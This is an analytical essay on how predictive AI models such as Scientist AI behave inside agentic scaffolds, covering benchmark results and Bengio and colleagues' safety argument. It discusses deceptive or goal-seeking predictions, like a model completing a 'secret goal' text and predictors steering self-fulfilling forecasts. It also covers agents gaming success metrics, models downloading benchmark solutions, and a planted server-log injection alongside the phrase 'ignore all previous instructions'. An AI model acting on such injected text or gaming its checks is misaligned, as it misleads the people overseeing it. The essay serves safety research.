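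The engineers rarely delete backups, because they care about things that the query and its measure of success leave out. Imitating the engineers preserves this reluctance without anyone having to explain it. Conditioning on success weakens it, and searching for actions by their consequences removes it.

An operator can restore some of it with a second consequence query, for example by asking how likely each action is to destroy data the company cannot replace. If the answers were 1% for A, 5% for B and 90% for C, a limit of 10% would rule out C. The scaffold would then choose B and succeed half the time. This protects only against harms that someone thought to ask about. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that optimising for a goal that is hard to achieve within the safety rules may lead to a loophole in those rules.

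The measure of success can also be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that always picks the action predicted to make the most people happy, as judged by cameras. It could choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. If the company defines success as a green light on its monitoring page, a command that changes the light may score higher than any repair.

A longer list of possible actions makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose the predictor gives 1% of useless commands a success probability above 95%. If the errors are independent, a list with three useless commands has about a 3% chance of including at least one with such a rating, and a list with a thousand almost certainly includes one. Bengio and colleagues call such apparently good options "false treasures", which exist in the model but not in reality. To prevent this, they want the predictor's output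 to reflect its uncertainty more fully.

### Predicting the wrong agent

A model that imitates people may perform badly because the person it predicts is incompetent. Karvonen had the chess network play from positions reached by 20 random moves, and it won only 16.7% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, possibly because the random moves looked like the work of bad players and so the network predicted more bad moves. When Karvonen changed the network's internal state in the direction associated with strong players, the win rate rose to 43.2% without further training. From the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

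A scaffold can cause this problem by accident because each query includes the history of earlier actions. If the first three commands were clumsy, a predictor may infer that a clumsy engineer wrote them and predict another clumsy command. An agent trying to repair the server would have no reason to continue the pattern.

The predicted agent may also be deceptive. Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of an answer for Claude Opus 4, including a thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a goal from well-known stories about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that the model's training had rewarded this goal, and more likely that the model drew on fictional AIs to complete the sentence. If a scaffold carried out a plan that followed from this text, the harm would be the same wherever the goal came from.

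Hubinger and colleagues are especially concerned about models predicting what other AI systems would write. When they had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the output ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". As AI systems produce more text, a predictive model should assign a higher probability to an AI author, and that author may have goals nobody intended. They therefore recommend asking models to predict the useful work of people in settings without advanced AI.

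Predicting people is not necessarily safe either. Yudkowsky points out that a system may have to imitate a person's planning to imitate the person well, which could bring back the dangers of an agent that plans. Long use can also make the situation described in the query implausible. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a model to run a company by simulating interviews with a chief executive such as Bill Gates. After enough oddly specific questions, an accurate model might predict that the executive would realize the interview is a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues do not know what the simulated executive would do then.

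### Improbable and impossible premises

When a model is asked to predict a rare success, unusual explanations for that success become more likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game, which in 1990 was likely played by outstanding people but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. They apply the same reasoning to asking a model for a full solution to the alignment problem written one year from now. People are unlikely to produce one so quickly, so the model might assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI having written the document to manipulate its readers. The model's prediction of such a document could be dangerous even if the model itself were not superintelligent.

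False reports are a more ordinary explanation. Suppose the server's disk has physically failed, and the available commands have only a one-in-a-million chance of bringing the server back. Suppose also that one engineer in ten thousand falsely reports success. If a query contains a report of success, that report has about a 99% chance of being false. Asking what the engineer who made it did would mostly reveal what people do before making a false report.

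Luck can mislead in a similar way. Russo describes a choice among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often land near 0 or 1. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes favours the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, however, most successes come from volatile options that happened to land near 1, and imitating those successes gives worse results on average than choosing at random. An operator who asks what the most successful person did may therefore get a risky choice that succeeded by luck.

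If a premise has a probability of exactly zero, there is no correct answer at all. A conditional probability is a ratio:

```
P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)
```

If x is impossible, this becomes 0/0. For example, a user might ask whether a server recovered, given both that someone deleted every backup and that nobody deleted anything. Any answer from 0 to 1 would satisfy the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues consider this a safety problem because an agentic process hidden in the model could choose among these answers to influence events without making its predictions less accurate. They therefore require queries to be consistent.

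One proposed safeguard against self-fulfilling predictions is to ask the model what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world. This premise may be false, but if it contradicts what the model learned in training, the answer is undefined.

A model can give a normal-looking answer to a question with an impossible premise. Hubinger and colleagues consider a video that subtly violates the laws of physics. A predictor might continue it convincingly as an animated film, so a user who meant to ask about the real world would get a prediction about a fictional one.

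### A claim made and a fact

Scientist AI predicts whether someone made a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Suppose a forum post says that deleting the backups on this kind of server is harmless. "Someone wrote that deleting them is harmless" is almost certainly true, but the probability of "Deleting them is harmless" might be 0.20 before anyone reads the post. If engineers would write such a post in 90% of cases where deletion is harmless and 30% of cases where it isn't, the post raises that probability to about 0.43. If the author sells storage and would write the post either way, the probability stays at 0.20.

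The contextualisation step turns unverified claims into records of who made them. It reserves a separate form, for facts, for measurements, proven results and the outputs of executed code. Hypotheses whose truth is unknown can also be written in this form. When a source asserts X, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "X is true" as one possible cause of the assertion. Another possible cause is the author's intentions. If many independent engineers report the same thing, its truth may explain all their reports more simply than a separate motive for each one.

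The designers hope this will keep the model from adopting an author's goals. An ordinary text predictor continues the storage seller's post with more sales talk. Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that the author wants to sell storage. LawZero applies the same reasoning to the instruction "ignore all previous instructions." The model would process it as a record of what someone wrote, and would not have been trained to obey it.

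Whether this works outside mathematics and science remains to be tested. Most available text consists of claims, so in many fields the model would have few directly confirmed facts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues expect the form used for facts to carry over to those fields, but present this as an assumption that needs empirical support.

Even if the separation works perfectly, it does not stop a model from accurately predicting what agents will do. "An engineer who wants this server running again will next delete the old logs" is a claim about the world that can be true or false, so an honest predictor has to give it the probability the evidence supports. A scaffold can use these probabilities to choose commands.

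The separation does not block consequence queries either. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, and the system withholds it. The danger in that case is clear from the question. It is less clear when a scaffold submits the question of whether deleting the backups would bring a server back within an hour. To detect the danger, the guardrail would have to predict that a program will act on the answer and that the backups hold the only copies of the orders.

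## How capable are agents built by scaffolding?

An agent can fail to repair the company's web server for several reasons. The model may not know that a full disk can stop a server. It may know this but have no command for checking the disk. Or it may have both the knowledge and the command, but try one repair that doesn't work and report that the job is done. An agent's ability therefore depends on the model's knowledge, the scaffold, and training to act, which is practice at choosing actions, reading their results and recovering from mistakes.

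A test score mixes all three. To separate them, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

| Source of ability | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | Models that know different things but have the same training to act, in the same scaffold |
| The scaffold | The same model in different scaffolds |
| Training to act | The same base model with and without practice as an agent, in the same scaffold |

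Anyone with access to a model can compare scaffolds, but isolating the effect of knowledge is harder because developers usually change what a model knows and how much it has practised at the same time. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the scaffold mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of a set of coding problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with the later Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold can't explain that rise, but we can't tell from the two scores how much came from knowledge and how much from practice.

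### Early measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements to a finished model. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C performs better once someone adds a scaffold. Let C′ be the amount of training computation that a model without the scaffold would need to perform equally well. The "compute-equivalent gain" is the ratio of the two:

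```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold helped as much as five times the training computation would have.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some exceeded 20. Where a method needed extra training, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. But many of the methods were not scaffolds. Some trained a model to use a browser, and others picked the best of a hundred answers. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

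Their clearest figure for an agent comes from LATS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action, tests the resulting code and returns to the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much computation to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem, so it partly replaced computation during training with computation during use.

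The measure fails when a scaffold makes a completely new task possible. One agent in the survey planned chemical syntheses and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. A language model alone cannot carry out a synthesis, however much computation goes into its training, so C′ does not exist.

Early coding scaffolds also outperformed models that were asked directly. Parsel, a scaffold from 2023, has a model split a problem into small functions, writes several versions of each, and searches for a combination that passes the tests. It solved 25.5% of the problems in a programming benchmark, while the models AlphaCode and Codex, sampled directly, solved at most 14.5%.

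Giving the model more freedom did not always help. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists GPT-4o at 23.2% with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose each step, and at 38.8% with Agentless, a deliberately narrow scaffold.

A scaffold can even make a model perform worse. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares how two models scored with and without SWE-agent, the scaffold that developers had fine-tuned them to use. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 5.85 when it simply wrote the answer and 24.51 with the scaffold. The larger one, with 32 billion, scored 66.57 without the scaffold but only 39.62 with it, because the scaffold allowed just ten steps. With 75 steps it scored 63.51, still slightly lower than without the scaffold.

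### One model, several scaffolds

Some recent comparisons suggest that an agent's performance depends heavily on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" to mean scaffold, cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software problems. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the model's developer, Anthropic. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, in which a single model's score varied by up to 28 percentage points across scaffolds.

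Differences like these are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies when the same model is rerun in the same scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small example with 15 customer-service tasks, in which GPT-4o's average score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 across four scaffolds. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold changed its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference half as large as GPT-4o's range.

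Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used reruns as a baseline in a much larger experiment. They ran seven models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and the fuller products Claude Code and OpenCode. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For the 45 hardest tasks, they counted how often an outcome changed between solved and unsolved.

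| Change between two runs | Problems with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| A different scaffold | 13% |
| A different model | 26% |

No scaffold consistently solved the most problems across the models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Scaffolds differed more reliably in cost. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but solved no detectably greater number of problems.

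There were exceptions. On the larger set of mostly easier problems, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. This was probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern across 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. These shares depend on what the researchers include. Adding a much weaker model would have raised the share for models, and adding a badly built scaffold would have raised the share for scaffolds.

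Outside coding, how models rank depends more on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings match across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark. The web-browsing figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

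These findings fit together if a scaffold matters mainly when it lacks something the model needs. A command line already lets a model read files, edit them and run tests, so additional coding tools may contribute little. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of problems. But a faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark can ruin a result. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

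A scaffold can also change how well a model follows rules. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), one Qwen model handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of banking cases correctly, depending on which of five scaffolds it ran in.

### General and specialised scaffolds

Operators can build a scaffold for one kind of task or use the same one for everything. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compares the two approaches on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Each test covered 25 games, and most scores are averages of three tests. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to human players.

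All four agents used OpenAI's Codex. The general agent had no code written for the games. A second version differed only in one instruction, which asked the model to stop and report when it was unsure instead of continuing until it had finished. No human read the report. A script sent back a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on.

A third version added a script that restarted a game after a defeat. The general agent already had the rule for restarting but had to apply it itself. The specialised agent also organised its observations by level and attempt, and had to maintain a written description of how the game worked. None of this gave it extra facts about the games.

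| Model and reasoning effort | General | With stop-and-report | With automatic restart | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Rodionov suggests that stronger models may need less supplied structure because they can work out useful procedures themselves. The results only partly support this hypothesis. The specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report agent shrank from about 18 points with the weakest configuration to 7 with the strongest. But scores cannot exceed 100, so any lead has to shrink as scores approach that limit. As a share of the gap between the stop-and-report agent's score and 100, the lead grew from 28% to 76%.

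The specialised agents also used more computation, so Rodionov's experiments do not separate the benefit of better procedures from the benefit of more computation. With the weakest configuration, the fully specialised agent cost about four and a half times as much as the stop-and-report agent, and with the strongest about one and a half times as much. The choice of model and reasoning effort mattered most, raising the stop-and-report agent's score by 56 points, three times the largest lead that specialisation produced.

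More experience did not always help either. In a separate maze test, Rodionov first let the agents solve seven practice mazes. This lowered the later scores of both general agents with GPT-5.5, but mostly helped with GPT-5.6 Sol. On practical command-line tasks, the stop-and-report instruction changed the score by only −1.5 to +2.3 points.

### Giving a language model a body

Robotics provides the clearest example of how an interface adds affordances. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave the same models several ways to control the same robots. A model could set the joint forces directly, write a program to control them, or send simple commands to a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated movements.

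The interface and the type of robot affected the score as much as the choice of model. When models moved a simulated robot arm directly, the best completed only 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks, and several completed none. They did far better when they supervised a pretrained controller, so some of the system's skill comes from the controller. On tasks the controller could already do, adding a language model made the results worse. Earlier models lost most of the controller's performance, while the best recent models preserved most of it. The strongest models also helped with tasks the controller could not do alone.

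Speed was another limit. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models could give fewer than one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model answered. Even so, no model got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a test of general language models on ten household and industrial tasks. The models ran in scaffolds made for coding and controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice, so anything it learned was stored in those files while its parameters stayed the same.

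The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model failed at certain other tasks. They got only five dishes into the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no laundry into the washing machine.

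The two robot tests used different tasks and set-ups, so they do not measure how much models improved between July and November. The November result does show that a company can use a general model and an interface, without a robot-specific model, to build an agent that walks through a room and picks things up. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that people may soon be able to connect such models to any physical robot, as they already can to digital tools, although slow responses and unreliable control remain obstacles.

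### Models before any training to act

Developers train today's leading models to act, so these models' results do not measure how well a model trained only to predict would act when given scaffolding. A coding model that edits a file, notices a failed test and tries again may have practised this many times during training. Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid such practice, so the performance of prediction-only models is more relevant to designs like it.

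For a long time researchers could hardly test this, because most scaffolds expect a model that follows instructions and answers in a fixed format, and base models often do neither. *APTBench* (2025) therefore turned agent tasks into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. These can test whether a model recognises a sensible next step, but not whether it can complete a long task.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models on complete tasks without retraining them. Because base models predict text, the scaffold gave them a partial record of someone solving the problem to continue, rather than instructions to follow. An instruction-tuned model wrote the first three steps of the record, and Qin and colleagues checked that these did not reveal the solution. When the base model wrote a command, the scaffold paused the model,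 ran the command and added the real result. It also gave a short hint the first time a model repeated itself or tried to finish without changing anything.

Six base models attempted SWE-bench Verified eight times each. The best model in one scaffold solved 37.7% of the problems per attempt, and another model solved 39.2% in a second scaffold. The weakest solved 4% to 7%. Some base models can therefore repair real software in a suitable scaffold, although they had help with the opening steps.

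The format of the text had a large effect. On 100 of the problems, the base model of Qwen3.5-35B solved 4.3% when the record was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when the scaffold used ordinary headings for the reasoning and simple tags around the commands. The second format resembles documents that a base model has often seen in training.

For two of the models, Qin and colleagues compared the base version with the version that the developer had trained further:

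| Model | Base, one attempt | Base, at least one success in eight | Further trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

The further-trained versions ran in the original scaffold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. It does suggest a weakness in the base models, which often looked at the right files and ran tests but were less likely to revise their work after a failed test. After a failure, the base version of MiMo-V2.5 made another valid edit 28% of the time, compared with 57% for the trained version. The base version formally submitted a solution in 27% of its runs, compared with 89% for the trained version.

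A model called "base" may not be only a predictor of human writing, because it may already have been trained on records of agents at work. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that the text used for initial training usually contains almost no such records, but that developers of leading coding models now add a separate stage with them before the final training.

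Qin and colleagues trained one of their models themselves, so they could test it before and after it was trained on agent records. When it had been trained on some examples of instructions and answers but no agent records, it solved 10.15% of the problems. At that point, 97% of its commands were valid, but only 36% of its runs produced a usable change to the software. After a training stage that included agent records, it solved 27.3%. The same stage also trained the model to handle texts four times as long, so the records may not account for the whole improvement.

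Singhal and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training a model to act. They compared three copies of a model. One got an extra stage of training on software data, another got a similar stage that also included agent records, and the third got no extra stage. All three then went through identical fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, the copy without the extra stage scored 59.7%, the copy trained on software data alone scored 60.5%, and the copy also trained on agent records scored 63.5%. These differences understate the total effect of training to act, because the fine-tuning taught all three copies to act.

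Of these figures, the 10% result comes closest to showing what a predictor can do without practice. The model was fairly small, so a larger predictor might do much better. It was also a text predictor that imitated the next step. An operator could instead use a Scientist AI predictor to estimate the consequences of each step, which may succeed more or less often.

### Will agents outcompete tools?

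If practice makes models better at acting, developers who avoid giving them that practice may fall behind. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools on intelligence as well as speed. Part of the argument is true almost by definition, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it behaves like a tool. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

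Another part is that a tool learns from a fixed dataset, which has gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work seldom show what happens after one. Some successes are also too rare to find by chance. Branwen imagines a dataset of random movements by a robot arm, which would probably never show the arm gripping an object, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An agent can try a movement, keep what works and try small variations.

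Branwen's best example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became better than any human only after playing against itself.

One reply is that a strong enough predictor, combined with search, may close the gap. A scaffold can supply much of what Branwen says a tool lacks by running experiments, recording the results and putting them into the next query. The predictor itself can also be strong. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues reached grandmaster level by predicting winning chances, and Branwen remarks on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

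These examples have limits. The chess network learned from another program's searches, so the compute-intensive exploration had already been done. A search also needs a way to recognise success. If a scaffold could always pick out a correct solution, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B would solve 56.2% of problems in eight attempts, compared with 49.4% for one attempt by the trained version. Even with such a scaffold, the base version of MiMo-V2.5 would solve far fewer problems in eight attempts than its trained version would in one.

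In software, tests often show which attempt worked. A company choosing a business strategy has no such test, so it would have to rely on the predictor's own estimates, including their errors. Trained agents can also use search, so a wrapped predictor could compete only if search brought it close to what a trained agent achieves with the same search. Comparing eight attempts with one does not test that.

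Eric Drexler disagrees with Branwen, arguing in work that Branwen's essay cites that tools for narrow fields will win in the market despite the advantages of agency. A hospital may prefer a program that only reads scans if it is cheap, accurate and easy to certify. But other users could still want agents.

The evidence so far supports Branwen's claim that practice at acting improves results, at least on the tasks researchers have measured. It does not show that the advantage will remain as predictors improve. A wrapped predictor can also matter for safety without matching the best agents, as long as it is good enough for what its operator wants. If it falls short, the operator may decide to train it to act, which costs far less than building a new model.

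### What a capability test can miss

Testing a model without a good scaffold underestimates what it can already do. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved about one software problem in 25 with the strict data format, but one in three with a better format.

The risk of underrating a model depends on the model and the task. Liu and Han found that a very simple scaffold did about as well as elaborate products on coding tasks when the model had been extensively trained to act. In such cases, an evaluator can learn a good deal from a standard set-up. The risk is greater for base models, for tasks with unusual tools, and for abilities such as robot control that barely exist without an interface. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing a model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. When the purpose is to find out whether a model could be dangerous, the highest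 score matters more than the average.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. One of the weaker base models that Qin and colleagues tested solved 7.4% of the problems per attempt. It solved 24.2% at least once in eight attempts, but none of them all eight times. This model would be useless to a company that wants its server repaired, but it might be enough for someone trying to break into a computer, who may need to succeed only once.

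Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In early runs with internet access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of their trials. They discarded these runs and blocked internet access. Looking up an answer is a real ability, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a problem that nobody has solved.

Scaffolds also improve after a model's release. An evaluator can test only those that already exist, while many people outside the developer's company can build new ones cheaply. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed that developers leave a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. For example, a developer that regards a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks as dangerous might act at 30%. The size of the buffer should depend on how much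 future scaffolds are likely to raise the model's score, and the measured gains range from nothing to several times the original score. Choosing the right size is especially important for open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

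## Does a safe model stay safe inside an agent?

Suppose the company with the web server replaces the language model in its repair program with a Scientist AI predictor, and the predictor is as honest as its designers hope. The scaffold still has a goal, compares commands by how well they serve it, and runs the best one. How much safer the program is depends on what the designers have shown about the predictor and how much of that still holds when a program acts on its answers.

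Bengio and colleagues published their safety argument in July 2026. It addresses one danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that distorts its answers to achieve goals of its own. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

### Training that never rewards the effects of answers

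A developer might save two versions of a predictor and let customers try each for a month. If the developer keeps the first version because more customers return to it, the developer has selected a predictor for its effect on people, even though nobody wrote a reward for popularity into the training code.

Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the answers, whether real, predicted or desired. The ban covers the training objective, the rule for updating the model's parameters and the rule for choosing among saved versions. Even choosing the version that made the most accurate forecasts after release would break it, since a system can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that earlier thinking about AI oracles had this flaw because it assumed the systems would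 be trained by reinforcement learning. A system rewarded for all its future predictions might lie today to obtain more computing power, or might prefer a world without people, which would be simpler to forecast.

Scientist AI would instead learn by explaining a fixed set of past data. It can still learn about the effects of its answers. If a forecast sets off a run on a bank, the developer may add a record of the event to the data for a later training run, like any other observation. The predictor can also answer questions about what would happen if the system released a certain forecast. But the developer must not choose between predictors based on the futures they bring about.

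The formal version of this condition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally probable given everything in the past, such as heads and tails in a coin toss next year, training has to treat a predictor the same as its mirror image, in which the two futures are swapped throughout. Favouring heads therefore gives a predictor no advantage in training. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check this by watching a model's behaviour. They have not worked out exactly how the formal condition relates to the informal one.

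### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

A predictor may influence events even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Consider again the bank whose customers believe whatever the system forecasts. Suppose the predictor estimates that the bank has a 2% chance of failing if the system announces 2%, and a 95% chance if it announces 95%. Both announcements meet the consistency condition that Bengio and colleagues set for a released forecast q:

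```
q = Q(y | x, do(the system releases q))
```

The scaffold, not the predictor, has to choose between the two values, because a question about a particular announcement has only one answer. The designers require the scaffold to use explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lower probability of harm, which would favour announcing 2%. If no value meets the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

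They examine a toy world to see whether a predictor could use this freedom to steer events. In it, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each tick. If the predictor forecasts a chance of a step to the right anywhere from 25% to 75%, that forecast becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden preference for position +10 could forecast a high chance of a step to the right when the marker is left of +10 and a low chance when it is right of +10. A predictor that fully meets the symmetry condition cannot do this, because the condition requires any pull towards +10 to match an equal pull towards −10.

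This protection is incomplete. The condition still allows a pull towards zero, the one point that doesn't move when left and right are swapped. It also constrains the training process rather than the trained predictor, which may still break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

An operator can steer events using a predictor that has no hidden goals. Someone who had bet on the bank's collapse could write a scaffold that releases the 95% forecast, and all of the predictor's answers would still be honest.

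### How likely is training to produce a dangerous predictor?

The designers of a system first name a harmful event H, for example that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. They then compare a deployment that releases all of a predictor's answers that pass the guardrail with one that releases none. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit chosen in advance. The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a rare event, an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the probability.

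They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a number that measures how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training, the following limit then holds:

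```
P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell
```

If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If R_shell were one in a thousand, the same C_bad would give a limit of 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The proof takes only a few lines, because a share that stays below the limit in every band also stays below it on average. Showing that R_shell and C_bad are both small is harder.

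The case for a small R_shell is that the harms in question require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine using the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, with severe harm to 100 initially healthy users as the event H. Suppose that harming each user takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly accepts, which makes 10,000 errors in all. Suppose also that only 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all of them would be:

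```
0.01^(100 × 100) = 10^(−20,000)
```

The designers warn that the 1% is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume errors are independent. R_shell is the share of predictors that produce the whole pattern, however the errors are related. One flaw can cause many errors. For example, if a predictor misjudges a certain kind of flattery in every conversation, that flaw might account for all 10,000 wrong decisions, and R_shell could be as high as one in a hundred. In an appendix, the designers also acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

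The case for a small C_bad rests on the training rule. No signal in training points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident, for instance if they shared some feature with accurate ones. This argument is plausible, but nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

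Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior behind the same guardrail. Someone still has to show that deploying the posterior this way would be safe. The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimates, so if the training data contain too little about a hazard, an accurate predictor will underestimate it and the theorem will not count the resulting harm.

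### What changes when a program acts on the answers

Bengio and colleagues' argument excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes that form no pattern. All of these matter more when the predictor is put in a loop.

A person who misuses an honest predictor to get a harmful plan still has to carry out the plan, unless a scaffold does it for them.

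A scaffold makes adversarial queries easier to arrange because it fills its queries with text from logs, emails and web pages, some of it written by strangers. When an engineer types every question, an attacker has to fool the engineer. With a scaffold, a visitor to the company's website might be able to leave a line in the server log stating that deleting the backups is the approved repair. Contextualisation should turn this line into a record that someone wrote it, which the designers expect to give partial protection. They require every newly imported document to go through this step before it reaches the predictor. An operator who skips the step and enters the line as a fact loses the protection.

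A model's accidental errors have more chances to cause harm inside an agent. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious error, a run of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. An engineer reading the answers might notice a strange command before running it, but the agent's loop runs it without that check.

When several predictors interact, they may fail together. Twenty copies of one predictor give the same wrong answer to the same question, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Predictors at different firms may also have to forecast each other's effects. If two banks' systems each publish a forecast about the other bank, neither can find a consistent value without knowing what the other will announce. The paper's theorem covers a single predictor and leaves open whether the safety properties hold when several interact.

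The scaffold's tools can also reduce the number of errors needed to cause a harm. The chatbot in the illustration can hurt people only through thousands of messages, but the repair program can destroy the customers' orders with one command. If each error has the same 1% probability, a harm that takes three independent errors has a one in a million chance of happening, compared with one in a hundred for a harm that takes one error. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. An operator who adds a powerful tool can therefore make possible a harm that the argument does not cover, without changing the predictor.

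Small risks can also add up over a long run. A guardrail that checks one release at a time might accept each of 500 releases because each raises the odds of harm by only 1%. If these increases compound, odds of one in 100,000 become about one in 700. The designers recognise this risk and require anyone deploying the system to check the whole sequence.

The comparison with a silent system also causes difficulty because, while an oracle that withholds an answer usually does no harm, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company without a working copy. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent therefore needs a safe fallback action, which someone has to design for each kind of task.

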